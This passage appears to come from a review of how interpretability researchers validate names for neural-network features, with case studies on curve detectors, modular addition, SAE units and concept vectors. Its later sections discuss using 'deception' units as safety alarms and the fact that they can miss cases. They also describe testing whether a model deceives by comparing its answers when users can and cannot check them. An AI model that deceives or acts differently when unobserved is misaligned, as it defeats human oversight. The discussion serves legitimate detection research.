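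These scores are low partly because the sum has many terms. For a sentiment unit, it covers up to eight other values, so a score of 0.29 means that steering changes those values, on average, at least 43% as much as it changes the intended sentiment. Bal uses a ratio that is easier to interpret, dividing the effect on the target by the *average* effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means that the edit changes its target about as much as it changes the other values on average. With eight other values, a score of 0.29 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3.

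The researchers tested whether the units interfere with one another by steering with two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sums predicted the combined effects almost perfectly, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. But units can have side effects without interacting. Suppose one unit raises the log-odds of "science" by 2 and of "past tense" by 1, and another raises "past tense" by 3. If steering with both raises "past tense" by 4, the units don't interact, but the first is still not a pure "science" unit. Showing that two features are separate inside a network therefore doesn't establish that they have separate effects on its output.

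The study covered only four concepts in simple sentences, and its probes measured what the last layer represents, not what the model wrote. The very strong steering may have caused some of the side effects. The study also chose units by how well they detect a concept, and Arad and colleagues had found that such units are often not the ones that control it.

### A transistor for one video game

Even a perfectly specific effect can suggest the wrong name. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They ran three video games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and removed one transistor at a time to see which games would still start. Many removals stopped all the games or none, but some stopped only one.

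A neuroscientist who found a brain cell like this might say that it is responsible for *Donkey Kong*. The same claim about the transistor would be wrong. Engineers know how the chip works, and no transistor has the job of running a particular game. Transistors belong to small circuits for general operations such as adding two numbers, and one game may depend on an operation that the other two don't need in order to start.

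Similarly, the "refusal" unit might mark the end of a user's request, and refusal might be the only tested behaviour that depends on this mark. Ablating the unit would then repeatably stop refusal and leave the other tested behaviours unchanged, but the name would still be wrong. Testing more behaviours makes this mistake less likely, just as testing more games would have shown that the transistor matters for other programs. To rule it out, researchers need to find out what the unit computes from its inputs and how later layers use the result.

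### Controls that make an intervention informative

Almost any ablation does some damage, so researchers need to know how much to expect from ablating an ordinary unit. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the effects of ablating units that respond to a single token with the effects of ablating random controls of matching size. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects differed significantly in all 26 layers for one family of SAEs and in 24 of 25 for another. This is good evidence that the units matter more than chance would explain, though a statistically significant difference can be small.

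The effect should also appear where the named concept occurs. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ablated the 150 units most strongly associated with concepts in each setting, using text that was not used to select them. A unit passed if ablating it hurt the model's predictions significantly more at positions associated with its concept than elsewhere. The study used control units with similar levels of activity, and tested its procedure on random directions, scrambled features, noisy copies of real features and units that almost never fire. It found that a strong association predicts a specific effect only imperfectly. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) similarly calls a feature "causal" only if removing it has a large effect that exceeds that of matched controls and is specific to the concept.

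Causal tests don't remove the multiple testing problem, as Enkhbayar points out. Researchers make it worse if they look at the results while an experiment is running and stop once the effect is significant. If they check a standard test with a 5% false positive rate ten times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 19%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes tests that stay valid however often researchers look. He also asks them to state in advance which inputs and edits a claim covers, since an explanation that holds when few variables are swapped may fail when half of them are. One version of his tests works like a series of bets. Researchers start with a capital of 1 and bet on the result of each intervention before they see it. If $B_t$ is the result, between 0 and 1, $m$ is the average expected if there is no effect, and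 $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, the capital after $n$ interventions is

$$K_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(B_t - m)\big)$$

Suppose $B_t$ is 1 if an ablation lowers the score of the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and both are equally likely when the unit is irrelevant, so $m = 0.5$. With $\lambda_t = 1$, each success multiplies the capital by 1.5, and each failure halves it. Eight successes in a row bring it to about 25.6. For an irrelevant unit the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so researchers may stop testing as soon as it does.

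Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* applies this idea to ablations of SAE units and also limits the false discovery rate. To select $k$ of $K$ candidates at a rate of $\alpha$, the method requires each selected unit to have a capital of at least $K/(\alpha k)$. On the task with Mary and John, Khera tested 89 candidate units in GPT-2 at a rate of 5%, and six passed. Each needed a capital of at least $89/(0.05 \times 6) \approx 297$, compared with 20 for a single unit tested alone.

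Knockoffs, the decoys that Enkhbayar used, selected none of the 89. They test whether a unit adds to a prediction, not whether ablating it changes the output, so the two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Khera's method made no false discoveries in ten runs on artificial data with known answers. Five of the six units in GPT-2 already had published interpretations that fit the task. This agreement is encouraging, but the test didn't use the labels, so a unit with a different label would also have passed if ablating it had the same effect.

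## Which named features have the strongest support?

A name can describe well when a feature fires and still be a poor account of what the network does with it. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, therefore grade the evidence separately for each kind of claim. Applied to the three claims that a name can make, their criteria look roughly like this:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
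|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: the unit fires on X | A few activating passages that someone selected | The label predicts whether the unit fires on new passages | The label also works on hard negatives and distinguishes the unit from similar ones |
| Causal: changing the unit changes the output as the name predicts | A few selected examples of changed behaviour | An improvement over a baseline, with checks on the model's other abilities | Matched controls, and tests of side effects, robustness and persistence |
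| Mechanistic: the network uses the unit as X | The unit is active along with others, or an edit without adequate controls changes the behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Inputs that differ only in meaning, controls for the SAE's reconstruction error, and tests of other routes to the same output |

By these criteria, an edit that works as predicted is only moderate evidence for the mechanistic claim, because it may work through a mechanism the network doesn't ordinarily use.

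Few studies try to provide the strongest kind of mechanistic evidence. Among studies that develop general SAE methods, the survey counts 58 that describe features or representations, 14 that edit them or build something with them, and 2 that trace how one part of a computation depends on another. The counts are more even for research on reasoning and adaptation, at 15, 15 and 8. A study can count in several groups, and the surveyors may not have recorded every secondary contribution.

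Two of the best-supported cases, a family of neurons in an image network and a small network that does arithmetic, don't involve SAEs.

### Neurons that detect curves

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied Inception v1, an image network whose developers trained it to sort photographs into categories. Nobody trained it to find curves, but ten neurons in one of its early layers seem to do so. Each responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels and prefers a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for the name "curve detector":

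1. When researchers adjust an image to make such a neuron fire as strongly as possible, they get a curve.
2. The photographs that activate the neuron strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately contain poorer ones.
3. Drawings of curves activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly.
4. If researchers gradually rotate a photograph, the neuron stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts.
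5. The weights that connect the neuron to earlier layers form a recognisable method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that use its output respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. A circuit whose weights the researchers set by hand, following the same method, behaves much like the original.

The first four support the descriptive claim. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines them more closely for neuron 379. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only these might have named it "clock". To find out what it was responding to, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to neuron 379. The main contributions came from the curves in the pictures.

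Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how active the neuron was on each. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve in the right orientation. But strong activations are rare, and the neuron fired weakly or not at all on most of the images he classed as curves. The researchers blame this partly on labelling errors and on how rarely clear curves occur in photographs.

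They therefore weighted each activation by its size. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on each of 100 images without curves and 100 on each of three images with curves. Only 3% of the images that activate it contain curves, but they account for 75% of the total activation (300 of 400). For neuron 379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. That is modest for such a thoroughly studied neuron, though some of the remaining 45% probably came from subtle curves that Cammarata missed.

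Drawings gave clearer results because the researchers could choose the curve themselves. Some simple drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted it by several standard deviations. The name is therefore more reliable for curves in general than for any single image.

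The last three arguments bear on the mechanistic claim. An early detector for small curves connects to a later curve detector through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. The strong positive weights lie along the curve that the later neuron prefers, so that neuron fires when small pieces of curve appear in those positions. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the hand-built neurons with the natural ones on drawings of curves with many radii and orientations, and finds that they respond similarly.

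The weights show that the network contains this method of detecting curves, and rebuilding the circuit confirms that the method works. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and that the neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves. None of their seven arguments involves removing the neurons and checking how the network's classifications change, so the evidence is much stronger on how the network detects curves than on how much its classifications depend on these neurons.

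### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have recovered a more complete mechanism in a network with one very limited task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got almost all the others right.

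For each input number $a$, the network computes $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. It does this for several frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and does the same for the other number, $b$. It then combines them with an identity from school trigonometry. With $\theta$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\varphi$ for the angle $w_k b$, the identity is

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

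This gives the network $\cos(w_k(a+b))$, and a matching identity gives $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$ by

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. When $c$ is right, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113 and every cosine is 1.

The network mainly uses five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone would barely distinguish some of the answers. For 100 + 50 and $k = 14$, the correct answer, 37, gets a cosine of 1, while the wrong answer 45 gets 0.998. If all five frequencies had equal weight, 37 would score 5 and 45 only about 1.4, because the other four cosines are not all near their peaks at 45.

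The named features are directions in the space of neuron activations, with names such as "$\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$". Nanda and colleagues took ten directions from the weights that turn neuron activations into scores, and measured the activations along each. Each named function explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along its direction. When they replaced the network's scores with the sum of five cosines, the error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its original value. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and ablating all the others slightly improved it.

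Researchers used the same features to explain how the network learned. It first memorised its training pairs and got most others wrong, then after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly. Ablations at different stages of training showed that the circular method had been growing steadily before this jump, which came while the network was discarding what it had memorised.

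This evidence supports all three claims. The functions predict the activations, the ablations have the expected effects, and the weights show how the network computes the functions and uses them to produce an answer. Researchers are also unlikely to miss a counterexample, because they can run every possible input, which they can't do for a language model.

The evidence is weaker that other networks add in the same way. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method with other primes and numbers of layers, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same identities in a network that adds numbers shown as images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which networks learned qualitatively different methods under different training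 settings. A researcher who finds periodic features in another network therefore still has to check how that network combines them.

Whether researchers can name a feature also depends on the mathematical description they choose. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use many frequencies at once, and researchers had considered their method less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the usual frequencies, which suit addition. Writing each number as a power of the same base turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. With frequencies based on these exponents, the network's features become sparse and readable, and those that had looked meaningless have simple names.

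### The Golden Gate Bridge unit

The best-known SAE unit is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024 they named it "Golden Gate Bridge" and tested the name in two ways.

In the first test, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 of the unit's activations on a scale from 0 (the label had nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the label cleanly described the text that activated the unit). Strong activations almost always occurred on references to the bridge. Weaker ones also occurred on references to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The unit also activates on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

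An outside critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's name fits only its strongest activations. It estimates, from a visual reading of the published graph, that these make up less than 10% of the total and that a typical activation is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations affect the model most and that very weak ones may not mean much. A reader commenting on the critique suggests weighting activations by their size, as Cammarata and colleagues had done for curves. This would show whether the many weak activations matter.

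The ratings cover only text on which the unit fires, so they can't show how often it fails to fire on text about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring this and leave it to future work. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The unit had the highest average activation in the dictionary on each sentence. It therefore responds to more than a few English words, but a handful of sentences that define the bridge is an easy test. The critique proposes searching a large collection of text for "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the unit's activation each time the phrase occurs.

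For the second test, Templeton and colleagues fixed the unit's activation at ten times its highest observed value, and the model then claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This is striking evidence for a causal claim because they had named the unit before steering, based only on the inputs that activated it. But the test used an activation far higher than any the model produces on its own, on prompts where the unit is usually inactive.

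Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a post for a general audience, describes the unit as "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". That would imply that the model relies on the unit when it deals with the bridge, which neither test examined. One could test this by ablating the unit and asking the model which strait the bridge crosses. If the model could no longer answer, but could still name the river that London's Tower Bridge crosses, that would be some evidence that it relies on the unit.

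### Two units for computer code

The same study describes a less famous feature with better evidence for its name. Templeton and colleagues noticed that it fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a short Python program. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, which showed that it was not specific to Python. They named it "code error" after finding that it fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions too, though they don't claim that it covers every kind of error.

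Fixing the unit at three times its highest activation made the model report an error in a correct program. Fixing it at a large negative value made the model ignore a real error and give the output of the corrected program. With a small change to the prompt, the model also rewrote the program without the mistake, though this result depended on the exact wording.

The negative edit tests more than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment because it interferes with the unit while the unit is active. If the model stops reacting to the error, its ordinary reaction probably depends on the unit or on something closely related. The evidence would be stronger if setting the unit to zero had the same effect, since an SAE never produces negative activations. Equally strong edits to other units would show how easily other disturbances stop the model from reacting to an error.

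Another unit fires on the names of functions that add numbers. Templeton and colleagues wrote two programs that differed only in whether a function called "bar" added or multiplied. The unit fired on "bar" only in the program where it added, so it can't be responding to the name. It also fired when "bar" called another function to do the adding. The unit was among the ten with the strongest estimated contributions to the model's output in a task involving an addition function, which is moderate evidence that the model uses it, pending an ablation.

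### Connecting several units

To test mechanistic claims, researchers often study several units together. They draw a circuit, a diagram in which the nodes are units and the arrows connect units that depend on one another. If they estimate the arrows from gradients, the diagram is usually called an attribution graph.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an arrow between two units in a published circuit can mean that the units are active at the same time, that they have similar directions, that a gradient suggests one affects the other, or that an intervention has confirmed the effect. Only an intervention directly tests whether one unit affects the other, though gradients help researchers choose which arrows to test.

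One of the better-supported examples in the survey is work by Marks and colleagues (2025) on grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. They tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) units by intervention and included the SAE's reconstruction errors as separate nodes. For example, if a plural subject raises the score of "are" by 3.0, the named units might account for 1.8 of this and the errors for 1.2. A diagram without error nodes would not show that 40% of the effect passes through something nobody has named.

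Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this work as evidence for a mechanistic role in the setting tested, which leaves open whether the same units handle agreement in other kinds of sentence. Their verdict covers the circuit as well as its labels. A unit named "plural subject" has better support if changing it affects the verb through the units the diagram predicts.

Researchers build some circuits with transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder learns to reproduce a network component's output from its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs an activation. This makes it easier to follow a signal through the component, but the transcoder may reach the same output by different steps. For example, a component could compute the absolute value of $x$ by choosing the larger of $x$ and $-x$, while a transcoder could get the same result by adding $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Researchers could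 then name one transcoder unit "positive number" and another "negative number", although the original component has neither unit.

### Names for languages and for reasoning

A feature labeled for a text's meaning may instead respond to its surface form. For example, a unit that fires on Russian text may respond to the Russian language or to the Cyrillic alphabet. Researchers can distinguish the two by writing Russian in Latin letters. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Verma and colleagues as a reason to suspect that many apparent language features follow the writing system. Unit 3450 in Bricken and colleagues' small model is labeled "Arabic script" rather than "Arabic", so the label correctly covers Farsi and Urdu.

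"Reasoning" is harder to test. Suppose a unit fires when a model works through a problem, especially on phrases like "wait" and "let me check". Researchers can insert these phrases into a recipe, or remove them from the solution while preserving its argument. If the unit represents reasoning, it should still fire on the rewritten solution but not on the recipe. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss tests of both kinds by Galichin and colleagues (2025) and Ma and colleagues (2026), and conclude that activation patterns alone don't establish that a feature represents abstract reasoning.

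Steering can't settle the matter either. Even if the unit represents the word "wait", strengthening it may make the model write "wait" more often, and so check its work more often and get more answers right.

### Relying on a name for safety

Names such as "deception" have the most serious consequences, because people may use them to decide whether a model is safe. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes between using a unit to steer a model and using it as an alarm, which need different evidence. A unit whose name fits only its strongest activations may still work for steering, since researchers can set its activation as high as they like, but a unit used as an alarm has to work with the activations that occur naturally.

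Suppose a unit for a dangerous behaviour fires on 1,000 passages, and 100 of them contain the behaviour. An alarm that responds to every activation would be wrong 900 times. If 60 of the 100 dangerous passages are among the unit's 70 strongest activations, an alarm that responds only to those 70 would be wrong 10 times but miss the other 40 dangerous passages. Someone who labels the unit from its strongest examples can't tell how many dangerous passages fall below the threshold.

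The argument that a model didn't deceive because its deception units were inactive holds only if those units rarely fail to activate when the model does deceive. Templeton and colleagues found this rate of missed cases difficult to measure even for a feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge.

A dictionary may not contain the relevant unit. The critique compares 22 safety-related units listed for Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary with those listed for the largest, and finds counterparts for seven. Units for betrayal and for spying on someone had none. A reader points out in the discussion that the published lists may be incomplete, so the count may be too low. It may also be too high, because one of the seven pairs matches "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with descriptions of people tricking others, which is a rather different idea.

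Lamsiyah and colleagues require a unit used as a detector to predict well on new data and to be compared with a suitable baseline. Stronger evidence would include tests in new situations and a check that the detector isn't relying on an accidental difference between the examples. To test a deception detector, researchers would need transcripts for which they know independently whether the model deceived anyone. They could then train a probe on some of the transcripts and compare it with the unit on the rest. If the probe caught many cases that the unit missed, an inactive unit would be only weak evidence that the model wasn't deceiving anyone.

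### Why exact names do better

Concrete names generally have better support than abstract ones, but a name can be well supported without being familiar. $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ is well supported, though few people have any use for it. Olah and colleagues also found neurons that fire where a coarse pattern on one side of an image meets a fine pattern on the other. Nobody had expected these neurons, but the researchers could draw suitable images and apply all seven of their tests. The Golden Gate Bridge is far more familiar, but a feature named after it is harder to test because nobody can say exactly which texts are about the bridge.

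An exact definition lets researchers produce examples and near misses without checking how the unit responds. It also lets them work out in advance which weights would compute the named property. Both are easier near the network's input, where there are only a few layers to trace, or in a network trained on a small task.

Olah and colleagues were fairly optimistic about more abstract features. They admitted that some tests take a lot of effort for a neuron that responds to dogs' heads, but they expected its weights to remain easy to read. That expectation depends on each neuron having one meaning. If two connected neurons have five unrelated meanings each, the weight between them could represent any of 25 connections. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reduce this problem, but researchers then have to check that the SAE's units correspond to steps in the network's own computation.

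Another reason "deception" lacks an exact definition is that a false sentence may be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a play, depending on what its author believes and intends. One of two identical sentences can be deceptive and the other not, so researchers can't tell from the words alone which should activate the unit.

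## How far does the comparison with psychological constructs hold?

Suppose an SAE unit has the label "deception" because a language model read twenty passages that activate it and found lies in most of them. Following Cronbach and Meehl, researchers would check this label by writing down the laws that connect deception with things they can observe, and then testing those laws. They would first have to define deception, for example as a speaker trying to make a listener believe something the speaker thinks is false.

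### A network of predictions for "deception"

Each part of this definition can be missing. Suppose sales fell by 40%, and someone says, "Sales were excellent this quarter."

- **Deception:** A manager who has seen the figures says it to an investor.
- **Honest error:** The manager has misread the figures and believes it.
- **Sarcasm:** The manager says it to a colleague who has seen the same figures and will get the joke.
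- **Fiction:** An actor says it on stage and doesn't expect the audience to believe it.

A unit for deception in this sense should fire only in the first case. The sentence is the same in every case, so any difference in activation must come from the context. Researchers would need many such sets, because the unit might be responding to a word in one of the contexts, such as "investor".

If an actor's character lies to another character, the definition covers that lie, although the actor deceives nobody. Researchers have to decide in advance whether such fictional lies count, because otherwise they could treat either result as a success.

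The nomological network for the unit might then contain these predictions:

| Prediction | Is it independent of the examples behind the label? |
|---|---|
| The unit fires on the twenty passages from which the model wrote the label. | No, this is circular. |
| It fires on new passages in which someone lies. | Yes, if researchers choose them without looking at the unit's activations. |
| It fires on statements that are literally true but meant to mislead. | Yes |
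| It stays silent on honest errors, sarcasm and lines in a play. | Yes |
| Its direction raises the scores of words such as "lie" and "trick". | Yes, unless the model also saw these words when it wrote the label. |
| Strengthening it makes the model mislead users about things it otherwise gets right. | Yes |
| Ablating it makes the model deceive less in situations where it usually deceives. | Yes |
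| A probe trained on honest and deceptive texts gives high readings on the same new passages. | Yes, if nobody used the unit to choose the training texts. |
| A retrained SAE has a similar unit. | Yes, but this repeats the same method. |

The circular prediction can hardly fail, because the label summarizes those twenty passages. The independent predictions, which can fail, vary in how informative they are. If the twenty passages came from crime novels, new passages from crime novels may share whatever else activates the unit, so they test the label less well than passages from other sources would.

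If the unit also fires on the sarcastic manager, it may respond to any gap between what people say and what they think, or the passage may have been a poor example of sarcasm. Researchers could rename the unit "saying what one doesn't believe", but they would need new passages to test that name. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data, then test it blind on networks they have not yet examined. This would stop them from adjusting the prediction to fit the result.

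### Deception and sarcasm by two methods

Sarcasm is a demanding second concept for Campbell and Fiske's table because it is so close to deception. Unlike psychologists, who can't make up the people they study, researchers studying a network could write 1,000 passages, 250 in each of four groups: deceptive, sarcastic, both and neither. A thief who rolls his eyes and says "Sure, *I* took the money" is being both. With equal groups, knowing that a passage is sarcastic doesn't help predict whether it is deceptive, so accurate measures of the two should be uncorrelated.

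Each passage gets four scores, from two SAE units and two probes. Rerunning a passage would give exactly the same scores, so the reliabilities in parentheses are correlations between the passages' scores and those of their paraphrases. All the numbers are invented.

| | Deception, unit | Sarcasm, unit | Deception, probe | Sarcasm, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, unit | (0.90) | | | |
| Sarcasm, unit | 0.61 | (0.88) | | |
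| Deception, probe | 0.45 | 0.38 | (0.92) | |
| Sarcasm, probe | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.30 | (0.91) |

The deception unit and the deception probe correlate at 0.45, but this is weak evidence of convergent validity because very little of the correlation is specific to deception. The deception unit correlates at 0.61 with the sarcasm unit, although deception and sarcasm are unrelated in these passages, so the two units must have something else in common. Perhaps both fire on quarrels. The deception probe seems to share some of this, because it correlates at 0.38 with the sarcasm unit, almost as highly as with the deception unit.

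The probes do better in this example, with a correlation of only 0.30, but that wouldn't prove that they are right. Units and probes read the same activations, so they can share a fault. A more independent method would be to ask the model the same questions twice, once when the user can check the answers and once when they can't. This method applies only to the model's own deception, but it doesn't use activations.

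### Has anyone run these tests?

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features scores them on 27 criteria. It places most features in its lowest tier, "Proposed", and says the strongest features come close to the next tier, "Causally suggestive". The case study is on a website whose home page names no author or institution, so the only support for its verdicts is the evidence it gives.

Mechanistic Validity is wrong about some of the tests it says nobody has run. It states that no comparisons between SAE features and other methods exist, but AxBench compared SAE units with concept vectors in 2025. Mechanistic Validity's page on measurement also lists a 2025 result by Mueller and colleagues in which SAE features did worse than raw neurons on a grammatical task in GPT-2. These comparisons show which method performs better, but they don't test whether a unit and a probe with the same name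 measure the same thing. A claim that only this test is missing may be closer to the truth.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* measured the side effects of intervening on a feature, and Marks and colleagues tested connections between units in their work on grammatical agreement, although the case study also reports that nobody has measured such side effects or mapped how features affect one another. The case study calls it circular to predict that a feature fires on inputs matching its label. This is true for the passages used to write the label but not for detection tests on new passages. The case study's multitrait-multimethod table covers only one concept, so it couldn't show discriminant validity even if every cell were filled.

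*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a shorter assessment that identifies the same main weakness. It rates sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility and as "maybe" on falsifiability and predictability. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets "maybe" on the other two.

### Measuring 1,036 concepts

The largest study of this kind, *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026), uses concept vectors instead of SAE units. It started with 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty, each defined in a sentence or two. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Matched stories share a situation and characters but express opposite sides. The researchers ran the stories through six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and computed a concept vector for each pair of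 opposites.

To check reliability, they split the stories into halves and computed a vector from each. The two vectors typically had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995. When each vector came from only eight stories, the similarity was 0.39 to 0.47, but the vectors still sorted new stories well, with median scores of 0.81 to 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5. A vector can therefore predict a concept quite accurately even when a second sample of stories would give a rather different direction.

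Some concepts had very similar vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness had a similarity of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference, compared with a median of 0.163 across all the other concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues asked whether these could be two noisy estimates of a single direction. A similarity of 0.943 is an angle of about 19 degrees. If two half-samples agree at $r = 0.994$, a standard correction predicts that two samples of the full size would agree at

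$$\frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{1.988}{1.994} \approx 0.997$$

which is an angle of about 4 degrees. The gap between warmth and empathy is thus more than four times the typical noise. For every concept in the three models they tested, the researchers found that the distance to the nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the noise, measured by the sines of the angles.

This shows that the vectors differ, but not that one measures warmth and the other empathy. Two thermometers can give reliably different readings because one hangs in the sun. A test of discriminant validity would use stories in which a character shows one trait without the other, such as one about a brusque surgeon who understands how frightened her patient is. The empathy vector should read high on this story and the warmth vector low.

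In the same study, vectors for the same concept computed from two writing models' stories had a median similarity of only 0.870 in Qwen3-8B. If the writing model counts as the method, two concepts measured by the same method (0.943) can be more alike than one concept measured by two methods (0.870), which violates Campbell and Fiske's third condition. The comparison is rough, because 0.870 is a median over all concepts and the figure for warmth may be higher. The vectors from one model's stories still sorted the other's almost perfectly, so a sorting test would not detect this problem.

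A vector that sorts stories well may still capture only their vocabulary. A classifier given only the words in the English stories reached a median score of 0.986. For example, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. Truthfulness and lying were harder to tell apart by words, with a score of 0.834. For ten concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral ones and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the new vectors had a similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the lowest similarity was 0.78. Most of these vectors therefore don't depend on a few distinctive words, though they could still depend on many less distinctive ones.

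The vectors also detected their concepts in real chats and web pages. A language model judge confirmed the concept in about half of the passages with the strongest readings. The judge saw only one pair of opposites at a time, so it could count a passage full of empathy as a success for the warmth vector too. The researchers warn that a high reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

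### What SAE units share with factors

An SAE and a factor model both describe a list of numbers as a weighted sum of a few unobserved quantities. The numbers are one person's test scores in a factor model and one token's activations in an SAE. Both methods need a further rule to choose among the descriptions that fit. Psychologists usually choose one with few factors per test, whereas the rule for an SAE is few active units per token. Applying the SAE's rule in psychology would mean assuming that each person has only a handful of the possible traits.

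If this assumption is true of a network, an SAE has an advantage over factor analysis. Suppose a network has two features at right angles that never occur together, so its activations are $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. An SAE with one unit per feature can represent each activation with a single unit at 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would require two units at about 0.71 for each activation, raising the sparsity penalty from 1 to 1.41. The penalty therefore selects the original axes, whereas correlations between test scores fit every rotation equally well. But if features often occur together, as colour and shape do, the penalty is lower for an SAE with a "blue square" unit, even though the network may have no such feature.

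In both fields, researchers usually do the mathematics first and name the results afterwards. Scherbakov and colleagues, for example, also looked for the main directions along which their concept vectors vary. They named the six strongest after the concepts closest to them, such as "valence" (good versus bad) and "authenticity". The same six appeared in all three model families, so they are reproducible, but the names could still be wrong. The directions also depend on the choice of concepts. A list full of pairs such as trust and betrayal will tend to produce a direction from good to bad, just as the factors found in a set of mental tests depend on which tests it includes.

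The researchers checked "valence" against something outside their list. They compared the difference between the average activations for five-star and one-star Amazon reviews with the average of all the concept vectors, which lies close to the valence direction. The similarity was about 0.3, while chance would give about 0.02 in a space of this size, so the name has some support. But a similarity of 0.3 means that most of the direction is something other than review sentiment.

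### What SAE units do not share with psychological measures

Psychologists usually start with a construct and write a test for it, whereas SAE users start with a unit and look for a construct. With thousands of possible words and only a few passages to explain, an SAE user can nearly always find a name that seems to fit. Concept vectors are closer to psychological tests because they start with a concept. But subtracting two averages always gives a direction, whether or not the network uses that concept.

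Factor analyses and SAEs also compare different things. A factor analysis compares many people, which is why Borsboom and colleagues warn that it can't show what would happen inside any one of them. An SAE compares many texts passing through one network, so its correlations describe a single individual but don't show whether other networks are similar. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a concept's similarities to the other 1,035 were nearly the same across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.987. Since every model was given the same stories, some of this agreement may come from the stories.

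The largest difference is that researchers can read every weight and change any activation in a neural network whose developers release it. Spearman and Thomson disagreed about what would happen if someone could change a single element of the mind, but neither could test this.

### Laws or a real attribute?

This access matters for an argument in Freiesleben's *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). The argument concerns tests of abilities such as reasoning, but it also applies to a unit named "deception". On Borsboom's realist account, a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. A realist who equated reasoning with this behaviour would be left with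 correlations, as in a nomological network, because behaviour on one task doesn't cause behaviour on another.

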